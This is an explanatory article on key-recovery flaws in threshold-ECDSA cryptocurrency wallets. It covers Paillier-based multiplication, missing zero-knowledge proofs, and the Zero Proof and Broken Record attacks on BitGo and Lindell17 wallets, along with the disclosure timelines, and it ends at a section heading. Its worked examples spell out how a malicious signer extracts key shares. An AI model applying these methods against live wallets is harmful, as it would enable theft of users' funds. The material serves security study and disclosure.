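# Key-recovery flaws in threshold-signature wallets and their lessons for secure computation

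## How a split key signs, and the checks that protect it

A cryptocurrency wallet stores a private key. The coins are entries on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, and anyone who can produce a digital signature with the right private key can move them. A threshold-signature wallet splits this key into pieces called key shares and keeps them on separate machines. Typically, the customer holds some of the shares and the company that runs the wallet holds others. When the customer wants to pay someone, enough of the machines exchange messages to compute the signature together. No machine ever holds the whole key, even during signing.

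The technique is a form of secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), so these wallets need threshold ECDSA, in which enough holders of key shares jointly produce an ordinary ECDSA signature. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2024) reports that such wallets protect hundreds of billions of dollars. Between late 2022 and August 2023, researchers showed that one dishonest party could take the entire key from many of them because checks that the protocols depend on were missing or faulty.

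Wallets split a key to guard against theft. A thief who breaks into the one machine that stores a normal key can take the money. With a split key, as Gennaro and Goldfeder put it in *Fast Multiparty Threshold ECDSA with Fast Trustless Setup* (2019), breaking into fewer machines than the threshold should give the thief no money and no information about the key. To sign, the parties have to compute with their shares without bringing them together. As Lindell points out in *Fast Secure Two-Party ECDSA Signing* (2017), if they pooled the shares to make a payment, whoever did the pooling would have the key after the first signature and could sign alone from then on.

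### The attacker holds a share

Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest adversaries, which follow the protocol exactly but try to learn from what they see, from malicious ones, which may send any message. Protocols that resist only semi-honest adversaries are much simpler and faster, but they are close to useless for a wallet, because an attacker who controls one of the machines can also replace its software.

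Gennaro and Goldfeder therefore design for a malicious adversary that may control all but one of the parties and, in every round, may wait for the honest parties' messages before choosing its own. No protocol can guarantee that signing will finish against such an adversary, because a party can always refuse to take part. Their protocol is meant to prevent forged signatures and keep the honest parties' shares secret.

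According to Makriyannis and colleagues, an attacker might block signing, obtain a signature on a message the other parties did not approve, or extract the key. They measure the last two attacks by the number of sessions needed. A session is one run of the protocol, here usually one attempt to sign. Taking control of a single party can mean hacking a phone or a server, but some systems require less. Blockchain bridges, which move assets from one blockchain to another, often let anyone who puts down some capital join the signing group.

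### Why ECDSA makes the parties multiply

ECDSA works by adding points on an elliptic curve, beginning with a fixed point G. Adding x copies of G gives the point x·G, and the sequence of points repeats after q additions, where q is a prime of about 256 bits for the curve that Bitcoin uses. Computing x·G from x is quick, but recovering x from x·G, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible in practice on a well-chosen curve. The private key is a random number x, and the public key is the point X = x·G.

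To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number k, the nonce, and computes the point k·G. The horizontal coordinate of that point, reduced modulo q, is r. Then

s = k⁻¹(H(m) + r·x) mod q

where H is a hash function, "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo q. The signature is the pair (r, s). Everyone can see r, s and H(m), which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and x. Anyone who learns k for even one signature can solve for the key: x = r⁻¹(s·k − H(m)) mod q. A threshold protocol therefore has to hide k just as well as x.

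Now split the key between two parties so that x = x₁ + x₂. In a rival scheme, Schnorr signatures, this would cause no trouble. Lindell sets the two side by side: a Schnorr signature contains s = k − x·e, where e is a public number, so each party computes k₁ − x₁·e or k₂ − x₂·e at home and they add the results. ECDSA has the inverse of k, multiplied by x. Write κ for k⁻¹ and split it too, κ = κ₁ + κ₂. Then

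κ·x = κ₁x₁ + κ₂x₂ + κ₁x₂ + κ₂x₁

Each party can compute one of the first two terms alone. Each of the other two terms combines a secret from one party with a secret from the other, and neither party will reveal its secrets.

There is a second product to deal with, because the parties need the point k·G and hold only shares of κ, the inverse of k. Gennaro and Goldfeder use an old trick. The parties also share a random number γ, jointly compute δ = κ·γ, and publish both δ and the point γ·G. Since γ is random and secret, δ gives nothing away about κ. But δ⁻¹·(γ·G) is κ⁻¹·G, which is k·G. After that each party holds a number σᵢ, and these numbers add up to κ·x. Each party publishes κᵢ·H(m) + r·σᵢ, and the sum of these is s. (In the full protocol the parties first check, in disguised form, that the sum will be a valid signature.)

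Signing with a split key depends on multiplying two secrets held on different machines. With more than two signers, every pair has to do this. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues count four such multiplications per pair for each signature in *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations*, or twelve for three signers.

### Multiplying under encryption

Most of the wallets in question do this with Paillier encryption, a public-key scheme that lets others add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants. The owner picks two large primes and publishes their product N, the Paillier modulus, usually 2,048 bits long. To encrypt a number m, anyone can pick a random ρ and compute

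Enc(m) = (1 + N)ᵐ · ρᴺ mod N²

and only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt. Two operations work on the ciphertexts without decryption. Multiplying Enc(m) by Enc(m′) gives an encryption of m + m′. Raising Enc(m) to the power c gives an encryption of c·m. A tiny case shows it. Take N = 35, so N² = 1,225, and set ρ to 1, which hides nothing but keeps the sums short. Then Enc(2) is 71 and Enc(3) is 106. Their product is 7,526, which leaves 176 modulo 1,225, and 176 is Enc(5).

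All of this arithmetic is done modulo N, so if a result reaches N, the owner decrypts only the remainder. With honest inputs that practically never happens, because N is far larger than any number the parties have reason to encrypt. A dishonest party, however, can choose inputs large enough to make it happen.

Multiplicative-to-additive conversion (MtA) is a two-party step that turns the product of two secrets into a sum of two numbers, one held by each party. Suppose Alice holds a = 7, Bob holds b = 5, q is 11, and Alice's Paillier modulus is N = 103 × 107 = 11,021.

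1. Alice encrypts 7 under her own key and sends Bob the ciphertext.
2. Bob raises it to the fifth power, which makes it an encryption of 35. He picks a random mask β, say 618 out of the range 0 to 999, adds it under encryption, and sends back what is now an encryption of 653. His own result is −618 mod 11, which is 9.
3. Alice decrypts 653 and takes the remainder modulo 11, which is 4.

The two results add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The product, 7 × 5 = 35, is also 2 modulo 11. Neither party has told the other its number.

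The mask keeps Bob's secret from Alice. Without it, she would decrypt 35, divide by her own 7, and get his secret. With it, she sees 653, which is consistent with every b from 0 (a mask of 653) to 10 (a mask of 583). The mask must come from a large range. If Bob had picked his from 0 to 6 and got 4, Alice would decrypt 39, divide by 7, and get 5 with remainder 4, which are his secret and his mask. Even the range up to 999 can reveal something about b, because a total below 70 or above 999 rules out some values. In this example, 7 percent of masks lead to such a total.

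Real protocols make that chance negligible by using a mask much larger than the product it hides. The product of two 256-bit secrets has at most 512 bits. According to zkSecurity's *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks*, the mask is usually 1,280 bits, so an edge case occurs with probability below 1 in 2⁷⁶⁸. The original version of Gennaro and Goldfeder's protocol drew the mask from an even larger range, all the way up to N, which hides b perfectly.

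MtA needs no further protection against a semi-honest Alice, but a malicious Alice can enter a number that is too big. Suppose she encrypts 1,000 where the protocol calls for a number below 11. Bob multiplies by his secret, 5, adds his mask, 618, and returns an encryption of 5,618. The mask covers only the last three digits, so the first digit reveals his secret. In the full-size version that zkSecurity describes, the attacker enters a power of two just beyond the mask's range and reads another party's key share from a single reply.

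Drawing the mask from the whole range up to N stops Alice from reading the secret this way, but the protocol is still insecure. Gennaro and Goldfeder consider an Alice who enters q² + a instead of a. The two are equal modulo q, so the signature is correct unless the total reaches N and wraps around. Whether it wraps depends on the size of Bob's secret. MtA would still be safe if run by itself, since neither party would notice the wrap. Inside a signing protocol they do notice, because the signature fails to verify. This is a selective failure attack, in which the protocol succeeds or aborts depending on a secret and so reveals part of it.

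### Proofs, and proofs about the proofs

Alice has to convince Bob that her encrypted number is small, and she cannot show it to him. This is a job for a zero-knowledge proof, a proof that a statement about a secret is true which reveals nothing else about the secret. The simplest one in these protocols is due to Schnorr. It convinces a verifier that the prover knows the x behind a public point X = x·G:

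1. The prover picks a random u and sends the point A = u·G.
2. The verifier sends back a random number e, the challenge.
3. The prover answers with z = u + e·x mod q.
4. The verifier accepts if z·G equals A + e·X.

The answer z does not expose x, because the random u hides it. A prover who could answer two different challenges for the same A could compute x from the difference between the answers, so someone who doesn't know x can prepare for at most one challenge. The prover must fix A before learning e, because a cheat who knew e first could pick any z, set A = z·G − e·X, and pass the test without knowing x.

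Waiting for a challenge adds a round of messages, so wallets use the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which replaces the verifier's random challenge with a hash of the statement and the prover's first messages. In Schnorr's proof, the prover computes e as a hash of G, X and A. Any change to A changes e unpredictably, so the prover must still choose A before learning e. This works only if the hash covers all the relevant inputs, which Nguyen and colleagues list as the public parameters, the statement and the earlier messages. If an implementer hashes too little, or combines the inputs so that two different lists give the same bytes, the prover can cheat again.

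A range proof, which shows that an encrypted number lies within set bounds, follows the same pattern. In Gennaro and Goldfeder's version, Alice picks a random u below q³, sends an encryption of it, receives a challenge e, and answers with u + e·a, this time without reducing it modulo anything. Bob checks that the answer is consistent with the two ciphertexts and is no larger than q³. If a were huge, e·a would exceed that bound for almost any e. If Alice is honest, a is below q, but Bob learns only that it lies between −q³ and q³, which is enough because N is around q⁸.

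Alice generated N and knows its factors, so if her proof used only arithmetic modulo N, she could exploit the wrap-around. The protocol therefore also makes her use a second modulus, which comes from Bob. Each party publishes auxiliary parameters, a modulus Ñ and two bases h₁ and h₂, that others use to build their range proofs. Alice must include h₁ᵃ·h₂ᵗ mod Ñ, computed with Bob's parameters and a random t. Because she does not know the factors of Ñ, she cannot tell where exponents would wrap around and has to treat a as an ordinary whole number.

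The check that protects Bob from Alice also puts Alice at risk, because she has given Bob the number h₁ᵃh₂ᵗ, in which only the factor h₂ᵗ hides her secret a. If Bob publishes h₂ = 1, that factor disappears and leaves h₁ᵃ. If he has also chosen an Ñ for which discrete logarithms are easy, he can compute a. To prevent this, when Bob publishes his parameters he must use a relative of Schnorr's proof to show that h₁ is a power of h₂, which ensures that the random t hides a.

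Bob must also prove in MtA that the b he used is the one that produces his public value b·G. Without this proof, he could use a different b, the signature would fail and, as zkSecurity notes, the others could not tell who was to blame. He must also prove that b and his mask are within bounds. Otherwise he could choose them so that signing fails whenever another party's share of the random number is large. With two parties, about one attempt in 65,000 would succeed, and in those the share would be unusually small when it should be random.

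Finally, the scheme needs N to be the product of exactly two large primes, but Alice could publish something else. If N has small prime factors, she can bypass the range proof and learn the remainders Bob's secret leaves when divided by those factors. A remainder modulo a 16-bit prime reveals only a small part of a 256-bit secret. But by the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders of a number modulo several different primes determine the number, as long as it is smaller than the product of the primes. For example, suppose a number below 105 leaves remainders of 1, 4 and 5 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 respectively. For each prime there is a multiplier that leaves 1 modulo that prime and 0 modulo the others, and here the multipliers are 70, 21 and 15. The sum 70·1 + 21·4 + 15·5 is 229, and subtracting 105 twice gives the number, 19. An ECDSA key share can be recovered in the same way from its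 remainders modulo about sixteen 16-bit primes.

zkSecurity describes two proofs that close this hole together. One establishes that N is the product of two different primes, but it would accept a tiny prime times a giant one. The other establishes that N splits into two factors of at least about 2²⁵⁶ each, but would accept factors that are themselves products of small primes. An implementer who includes only one of the two has a modulus check that an attacker can walk around. The full protocol that zkSecurity is explaining uses more than ten different zero-knowledge proofs, and nearly all of that is the price of malicious security. Its semi-honest core fits on half a page.

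### The protocol families

People in the field refer to the protocols by authors' names or initials and year.

- Lindell17 is for two parties. One of them holds the other's key share in encrypted form and computes most of the signature under encryption, and the other decrypts, finishes it and checks that it is valid, which takes the place of most of the proofs.
- GG18 is Gennaro and Goldfeder's protocol for any number of parties, with MtA between every pair. Its successor GG20 adds a way to find out who caused a failed run, which HashCloak's *(t, n) case from Gennaro & Goldfeder (2020)* sets out.
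- CGGMP21 builds on GG18 and adds proofs about the moduli. In the version that Makriyannis (2020) presented as *UC Non-Interactive, Proactive, Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Aborts*, the parties can do all rounds but the last before they know what they are going to sign.
- DKLS, the work of Doerner, Kondi and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold ECDSA from ECDSA Assumptions*, and of related papers from 2018 and 2023, drops Paillier. It multiplies by oblivious transfer, in which a receiver picks one of a sender's two messages and the sender does not find out which.

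Dropping Paillier avoids the problem of bad moduli, but checks are still needed. Makriyannis and colleagues state that none of their attacks work against the 2023 DKLS protocol. But Trail of Bits reported in *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) that a malicious party could recover the key from an implementation based on oblivious transfer by provoking selective aborts.

### Where the flaws come from

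Makriyannis and colleagues trace weaknesses in such protocols to three origins, which affect who has to fix them. A sound security proof can still rest on a weak assumption, as happened with a variant of GG18. Range proofs are the most computationally demanding part of the protocol, so Gennaro and Goldfeder also described a version without them. They conjectured that leaving out the proofs would leak too little information to matter, and supported this with assumptions they called new and non-standard. In 2021, an attack on those assumptions broke the variant. The published signing time, 29 milliseconds plus 24 for each signer after the first, is for this variant, so an engineer who chose GG18 for its speed was relying on a benchmark of the version that was later broken.

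Mistakes in the protocol or its security proof are less common. Also in 2021, cryptographers found that both GG18 and GG20 let a malicious party learn something about the random numbers behind a signature. Nobody managed to use this to commit a theft, but the designers changed the protocols. According to its record, the December 2021 revision of Gennaro and Goldfeder's paper fixes issues in the protocol and the proof. Part of the repair was to shrink the mask from the full range of N to about 1,280 bits.

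Makriyannis and colleagues judge that the most common source of flaws, by far, is code that departs from the paper. The 2021 repair shows how easily this happens even to careful people, since most libraries never adopted the smaller mask and for years nearly all deployed code differed from the current text. Skipping proofs is a worse departure, and a tempting one. When every party is honest, a wallet that skips them produces the same valid signatures as one that runs them all, only faster, and no ordinary test will show the difference.

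## BitGo: signing without zero-knowledge proofs

BitGo holds cryptocurrency for institutions, and its threshold wallet for Ethereum omitted all of these zero-knowledge proofs. Makriyannis and colleagues, who work for the rival wallet company Fireblocks, call the protocol BitGoTSS and describe it as a "bare-bones" GG18. The parties split the key, exchange Paillier moduli, run MtA and combine the results as in GG18, but each accepts whatever modulus and ciphertext the other sends. Such a protocol is suited to semi-honest parties, but the wallet faces malicious attackers.

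Cryptographers knew that a malicious party could exploit a signing protocol without zero-knowledge proofs. But as far as Makriyannis and colleagues knew, nobody had shown how to extract more than a few bits of the key, however many signatures the protocol produced. Their attack, Zero Proof, extracts the whole key in the first round of the first signing attempt, before any signature exists.

### A modulus made of prime pairs

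In MtA, Bob answers Alice's ciphertext V with

C = Vˣ · (1 + N)ᵝ · ρᴺ mod N²

where N is Alice's modulus, x is Bob's key share, β is his mask and ρ is the random number in his encryption. BitGo's code drew β from the full range up to N, as the original GG18 did.

Alice cheats by building N from pairs of primes p and q with q = 2p + 1, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, and by sending the number 4 in place of a ciphertext. In the rest of this section, q means one of these primes, not the 256-bit number in the signature formula. Bob's software checks neither N nor the ciphertext, so it replies with 4ˣ · (1 + N)ᵝ · ρᴺ. Alice divides the reply by one of her q's and looks at the remainder.

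The mask disappears modulo q because q divides N. N is 0 modulo q, so (1 + N)ᵝ is 1 for any β. In the earlier example with N = 35, the encryptions of 2 and 3 were 71 and 106, which likewise both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, a factor of N.

The same thing happens with an honest modulus, but there the factor ρᴺ hides x, because as ρ varies, ρᴺ takes every nonzero remainder modulo q equally often. Alice's prime pairs remove this protection. By Fermat's little theorem, any number not divisible by q equals 1 modulo q when raised to the power q − 1, which here is 2p. So the square of ρᵖ is 1 modulo q, and ρᵖ itself must be 1 or −1. Since N is an odd multiple of p, ρᴺ is also 1 or −1. It therefore has only two possible values instead of 2p, and Alice is left with either 4ˣ or −4ˣ modulo q.

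She can remove the sign by raising the remainder to the power p + 1, as Fireblocks explains in its technical report. This exponent is even, so a minus sign disappears. The rest becomes 4ˣᵖ · 4ˣ, and since 4ᵖ is 2²ᵖ, which is 1 by Fermat's theorem again, only 4ˣ remains. The number 4 matters only because it is a square, so another square would also work.

The powers of 4 modulo q repeat after p steps, so Alice can learn only the remainder of x modulo p from 4ˣ. She finds it by trying every exponent up to p. A very large p would make this discrete logarithm problem infeasible, so she uses sixteen pairs, each with a p about 16 bits long. The search takes roughly a million trials in total, which take a few seconds. Alice then uses the Chinese remainder theorem to combine the sixteen remainders into Bob's 256-bit share. The pairs fill only about a quarter of a 2,048-bit modulus, so she multiplies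 in one large prime to bring N up to the expected length.

### The attack in small numbers

Suppose Alice uses the pairs (3, 7), (5, 11) and (23, 47). The product of all six numbers is N = 1,248,555. Bob's key share is x = 52, and he happens to encrypt his mask with ρ = 2. Alice sends 4 and divides his reply by 7, 11 and 47.

| p | q | Bob's reply mod q | Raised to the power p + 1 | Powers of 4 mod q | x mod p |
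|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 4, 5, 9, 3, 1 | 2 |
| 23 | 47 | 7 | 7 | 4, 16, 17, 21, 37, 7, … | 6 |

These remainders are the same for every mask Bob could have chosen. The 6 in the second row is −5 modulo 11, because ρᴺ came out as −1 there. It isn't a power of 4, but raising it to the sixth power gives 5, which is. Alice now has the residues 4, 5 and 7, which are first, second and sixth in their lists of powers, so x leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 6 when divided by 3, 5 and 23 respectively. The only number below 3 · 5 · 23 = 345 that meets all three conditions is 52.

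To go unnoticed, Alice still has to finish the signature. She can't decrypt Bob's reply in the normal way, because anything properly encrypted under her N is 1 or −1 modulo each q, so 4 is not an encryption of any number. But once she knows x, she can divide the reply by 4ˣ, which leaves an ordinary encryption of the mask, and she can recover the mask from that. Bob has also raised the 4 to a second secret, his share of a random number used in the signature, and the same method gives her that. She can then complete a valid signature, and Bob sees a normal session. If there are more signers, she sends the same N and the same 4 to all of them and collects every share in the same round.

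### Extraction from the live service

Fireblocks first found the flaw in BitGoJS, BitGo's client-side library. On 5 December 2022, its researchers tried the attack on BitGo's servers. They created a wallet on Ethereum's main network, where coins have real value, with one key share on their own device and another at BitGo. They extracted BitGo's share during a single signature and reconstructed the complete private key. According to Fireblocks, the attack required only a free BitGo account and a small piece of JavaScript.

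BitGo kept its share in a hardware security module, a device built so that keys cannot be copied out of it, and enforced rules on who could send how much. Neither protection stopped the attack. The researchers requested a routine signing computation from the device, and the output contained the share. Someone who holds the full key can sign on any computer, where BitGo's spending rules don't apply. Fireblocks describes an employee with limited permission to initiate transactions who uses one transaction to take the key and empties the wallet later. An intruder at BitGo could also wait for a customer to start a payment and take the customer's share.

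Fireblocks told BitGo about the flaw on the afternoon of 5 December, and BitGo acknowledged the report that evening. According to Fireblocks, BitGo wrote on 9 December that only developer accounts on a test network were affected. Early the next morning, the researchers repeated the attack on the main network and extracted the share again. By that afternoon, BitGo had disabled withdrawals from these wallets. It released a patch in February 2023 and gave customers until 17 March to install it. Fireblocks published its findings that day.

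BitGo and Fireblocks disagree about how many people were at risk. In The Block's *Fireblocks claims it detected vulnerability, now patched, in competitor BitGo's TSS wallets* (2023), a BitGo spokesperson said the wallet was in early access, open to only 20 developers, some of them BitGo's own staff, and that no client stored assets in it. BitGo also said it was pursuing legal remedies. Fireblocks answers that BitGo had announced general availability in October 2022. But Fireblocks overstated the risk in its press release by saying the flaw would have exposed the keys of every BitGo user, since its technical report limits the problem to one type of Ethereum wallet. Neither company reported a theft.

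BitGo called the flaw "a known gap" in a reply quoted by OODA Loop, and told The Block that its public code already documented the issue. BitGo may well have known that the proofs were missing, but it is less likely that it knew how much an attacker could extract without them, since no published attack had taken more than a few bits from such a protocol. A team that expects a leak of a few bits might reasonably leave the proofs for a later release. Zero Proof made that delay dangerous, because a stolen share stays valid after an update and the theft can leave no failed signatures behind. Fireblocks therefore recommended that owners of the older wallets create new ones and move their funds.

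### Why one more check would not have been enough

Requiring Alice to prove that no prime factor of N divides another prime factor minus 1 would have been enough to stop Zero Proof, because in her modulus every p divides its q − 1. The standard proof has the owner of N compute N-th roots of random numbers. With a properly formed N, every number that shares no factor with N has such a root, and the owner can find it. With Alice's N, the only N-th powers modulo q are 1 and −1, so only about one number in p has a root. For sixteen pairs, her chance of being able to answer a single random challenge is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Fireblocks notes that Gennaro, Micciancio and Rabin essentially explained the weakness in 1998 and that the GG18 paper refers to their work.

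Makriyannis and colleagues regard any patch aimed at their specific attack as "merely superficial". Adding this proof alone would have left BitGo's protocol open to other attacks, because the protocol has no defences against malicious parties. For example, Alice could pick small primes that don't come in pairs. Her modulus would then pass the test above, as such moduli did in several wallets that used proofs. She could then guess remainders of Bob's share and see which guesses lead to a valid signature, recovering the key in around a million attempts instead of one. Later stages of the protocol lacked other proofs, and Fireblocks expected these gaps to allow further attacks.

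A 2021 attack called Alpha-Rays had also shown the danger of leaving proofs out. It broke the variant of GG18 without range proofs. *Alpha-Rays*, a commentary by the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, explains that Dmytro Tymokhanov and Omer Shlomovits, who discovered the attack, also had a faster one that worked on the version with full proofs if programmers had left out one of its checks. With either attack, one compromised signer could recover everyone else's key shares after a few attempted signatures. BitGo launched its wallet in 2022 with even fewer proofs than the variant Alpha-Rays had broken.

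Alpha-Rays does not work against BitGo's protocol. It relies on a value that Bob publishes during MtA, the point β·G, which commits him to his mask without revealing it. If Alice enters an oversized number, the total Bob computes can wrap around N several times, and each wrap shifts the matching point on the curve by a known amount. Alice can use β·G to count the wraps, and their number depends on Bob's secret. Makriyannis and colleagues point out that BitGo's parties never exchange β·G. BitGo had removed it along with much of the rest of GG18, so anyone who tested the wallet against the best-known attack of the time would have seen the attack fail.

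### What BitGo did

BitGo at first added the zero-knowledge proofs it had left out. The release notes for its core library list range proofs in February 2023, along with a smaller mask "per revised whitepaper", apparently the change that Gennaro and Goldfeder made in December 2021. In April it added proofs for the auxiliary parameters. BitGo did not make proofs about the Paillier modulus mandatory until 13 June, about four months after the patch and some weeks after Makriyannis and colleagues began warning other vendors about bad moduli.

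The new proofs also had bugs. In May BitGo fixed an incorrect check in the code that verified range proofs. The notes for its separate MPC library list a September fix for a "0 values attack" on the same proofs. Later that month BitGo added phase 5 of GG18, the disguised check that the signature will be valid. Restoring the main parts of the published protocol took BitGo more than nine months from the first report. For most of that time, its customers were signing with a partly restored version.

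BitGo then abandoned Paillier for these wallets. BitGo's *MPCv2*, a product note of 24 June 2024, introduced a new protocol for ECDSA assets, which became the default in the core library two days later. The new wallets use software from Silence Laboratories, built on the 2023 DKLS protocol. Alice no longer sends a Paillier modulus, so she can't hide her prime pairs in one. Existing wallets did not switch automatically, so BitGo also wrote code to convert their keys to the new protocol.

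## Two-party wallets that kept signing after a failed signature

BitGo left out proofs that its protocol needed, but Lindell17, the two-party protocol behind wallets from Zengo and Coinbase, uses few proofs in its signing phase by design. It instead requires the parties to stop signing permanently after an invalid signature. Deployed wallets treated an invalid signature as an error and tried again, which let a dishonest party learn the other's key share one bit at a time. Makriyannis and colleagues found no safe implementation.

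### Signing with one ciphertext

Lindell17 avoids most of the work of MtA by giving one party an encryption of the other's share in advance. Alice is again the attacker and Bob the victim, but this time the Paillier key belongs to Bob. When they set up the wallet, Bob encrypts his share x_B under his own key and sends Alice the ciphertext. He also proves that his modulus is suitable and that the ciphertext contains the number behind his public point x_B·G. The setup takes about 2.4 seconds, which Lindell considers acceptable because it happens only once. To sign a message m:

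1. Alice picks a random k_A and Bob picks a random k_B. They exchange the points k_A·G and k_B·G, with Schnorr proofs, and each computes k_A·k_B·G. Its horizontal coordinate gives r.
2. Alice computes an encryption of s′ = k_A⁻¹(H(m) + r·x_A) + k_A⁻¹·r·x_B and sends it to Bob. She knows every number in this formula except x_B, and for that she uses the ciphertext from the setup.
3. Bob decrypts s′, multiplies it by k_B⁻¹ modulo q to get s, and checks the signature. If it is valid, he outputs it.

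(This is the version that Makriyannis and colleagues describe, in which the key is x_A + x_B. Lindell multiplies the shares instead, but the attack works either way. Alice also adds a random multiple of q to s′, which makes no difference to the signature but keeps Bob from learning anything extra from the size of the number.)

Bob checks the signature, so Alice doesn't have to prove anything about her ciphertext, which saves a lot of time. In Lindell's tests, a signature took 37 milliseconds on one core, while the best earlier protocol took about a second on four cores.

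### One failure is the limit

Bob's check stops bad signatures from getting out, but Alice usually finds out whether it passed. Lindell described the danger in a 2017 paper: if Alice could make a ciphertext that leads to a valid signature when the lowest bit of Bob's share is 0 and an invalid one when it is 1, she would learn that bit by seeing whether Bob aborts. Later in the paper, Lindell sketches how to find the rest by binary search. Alice adds a number to the encrypted share that pushes the total past N only if the share is at least q/2. Wrapping around N corrupts the result, so she learns from whether Bob aborts which half of the range the share is in, and she can repeat this on that half.

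Lindell's protocol requires all signing to stop if either party aborts at any point. The security proof depends on this rule. It shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also forge ordinary ECDSA signatures, using a simulator that imitates Bob without knowing his share. The simulator can't tell a good ciphertext from a bad one, so it guesses in advance which session will be the first to fail. It can't continue past that session, so the proof guarantees nothing if the parties keep signing.

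A selective failure attack may reveal only one bit of a secret per session, but the victim uses the same secret in the next session, so the attacker can learn more of it by repeating the attack. The same problem occurs in signing protocols based on oblivious transfer and in SPDZ, a family of general-purpose MPC protocols.

Fireblocks' *Lindell17 Abort Vulnerability Technical Report* places the flaw where the protocol meets the surrounding system, which probably explains why so many teams missed it. Cryptographers treat an abort as final, but software engineers are used to retrying failed requests. A library can carry out every step of a signing session correctly and still leave the application to decide whether to start another after an abort.

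The paper could also have been clearer. In a footnote to the rule in one version, Lindell says that stopping everything is unnecessary under a second, less standard assumption. But in the same version he defines that assumption so that the attacker gets no more answers after the first failure, and he thanks Rosario Gennaro for pointing out that this condition was necessary. The footnote probably predates this correction. In the abstract of the 2021 revision, he states unambiguously that if one of several simultaneous sessions aborts, all of them must.

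### Reading the share one bit at a time

The Broken Record attack, by Makriyannis and colleagues, exploits the mismatch between the signature's arithmetic, which is modulo q, and Paillier's, which is modulo N.

Halving a number modulo 35 means multiplying it by 18, because 2 · 18 = 36, which is 1 modulo 35. Half of 6 is therefore 6 · 18 = 108, which reduces to 3, as in ordinary division. Half of 7 is 7 · 18 = 126, which reduces to 21. This is correct, since 2 · 21 = 42 reduces to 7, but 21 is much bigger than 7. In general, halving modulo N turns an even x into x/2 and an odd x into (x + N)/2.

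Suppose N is 35, q is 11, and Alice halves Bob's encrypted share modulo 35. If the share is 6, Bob decrypts 3, which is also half of 6 modulo 11. If the share is 7, he decrypts 21, which is 10 modulo 11. But half of 7 modulo 11 is 9, so his signature is invalid.

Alice chooses k_A = 2 instead of a random number, so that computing s′ involves dividing by 2 modulo q. Her Schnorr proof still passes because she knows k_A. She divides every term modulo q except the one with Bob's share, which she divides modulo N. That term also contains r, and if r is even, the product is even whatever the share is. In that case she uses r + q, which is odd and equal to r modulo q. (The paper by Makriyannis and colleagues reverses this condition, apparently because of a misprint. Fireblocks gives it correctly.) A valid signature then means that the lowest bit of the share is 0, and an invalid one means that it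 is 1.

For the second bit, Alice chooses k_A = 4. She subtracts the bit she already knows from the encrypted share, which leaves an even number. Dividing this by 4 modulo N gives the ordinary quotient only if the second bit is 0. She then adds back the known part, divided by 4 modulo q, so that the total matches the formula. In each later session, she doubles the divisor and subtracts all the bits found so far.

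With the same small moduli, four sessions are enough to extract a share whose value is 6 (0110 in binary). To keep the numbers short, r is 1 and the table leaves out the terms Alice computes honestly.

| Session | Divisor | Part already known | Bob decrypts | Modulo 11 | Correct value | Signature | Bit learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | valid | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 19 | 8 | 7 | invalid | 1 |
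| 3 | 8 | 2 | 21 | 10 | 9 | invalid | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | valid | 0 |

In the third session, for example, Alice subtracts 2 from the share and divides the remaining 4 by 8 modulo 35, which gives 18. She then divides 2 by 8 modulo 11, which gives 3, and adds it to the 18. Bob decrypts the sum, 21.

A real share has 256 bits and takes 256 sessions. Fireblocks estimates that Alice can stop after about 200 and find the rest by brute force. Finding the remaining 56 bits is easy because a standard method for discrete logarithms needs only about the square root of the number of candidates, or 2²⁸ steps.

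Unlike Zero Proof, the attack on BitGo, this one causes frequent failures, in about half the sessions, because about half the bits of a random share are 1. If Bob had obeyed the rule and stopped at the first invalid signature, Alice would have learned two bits on average.

### The test on Zengo

Makriyannis and colleagues tried the attack on Zengo, which makes a consumer wallet app, in late March 2023. (Fireblocks' technical report dates the discovery to April.) They set up a wallet on Ethereum's main network with one share on their own device and the other on Zengo's server. After 256 signatures they had the server's share and could reconstruct the private key.

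Only the party that completes the signature is at risk, so the danger depends on which party has that role in a company's wallet. If the server completes signatures, as Zengo's did, the attacker has to control the customer's device. Fireblocks points out that a server typically answers automatically and sets no tight limit on requests, so the attacker can send them in quick succession. The attacker doesn't need the server to report a failure, because they can check whether the transaction appears on the blockchain.

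If the customer's device completes signatures, an attacker who has broken into the server can recover the customer's key share. This is slower when the customer has to approve each transaction, and hundreds of requests would look suspicious. But Fireblocks thinks a patient attacker could spread them out, since customers who see an occasional payment fail may blame an unreliable app and retry.

Zengo stresses that an attacker would have needed malware on a particular user's phone, and that infecting an up-to-date phone requires an unknown flaw of the kind usually associated with governments. The attack on its servers did threaten one user at a time, but a split key is meant to withstand malware on one device.

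Five vendors or open-source libraries had the flaw, including Coinbase's wallet-as-a-service library, which other companies use to build wallets into their products. Makriyannis (2023), in the conference talk *Small Leaks Billions Of Dollars*, counted 16 affected vendors and libraries across all four of the team's attacks. Fireblocks began warning companies in early May and published its findings on 9 August. The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that day as CVE-2023-33242. MITRE's entry, *Lindell17 TSS Abort Mishandling* (2023), lists its severity as 9.6 out of 10.

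Fireblocks praised Coinbase and Zengo for fixing the problem promptly, and Zengo's technology chief, Tal Be'ery, thanked Fireblocks for the disclosure. There was no public quarrel like the one with BitGo. Both companies told Fireblocks that they had checked and that nobody had exploited the flaw against their wallets. An attack would have left around a hundred invalid signatures for one key, so any company that logged invalid signatures should be able to spot an attack easily.

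### Locking the wallet or proving the message

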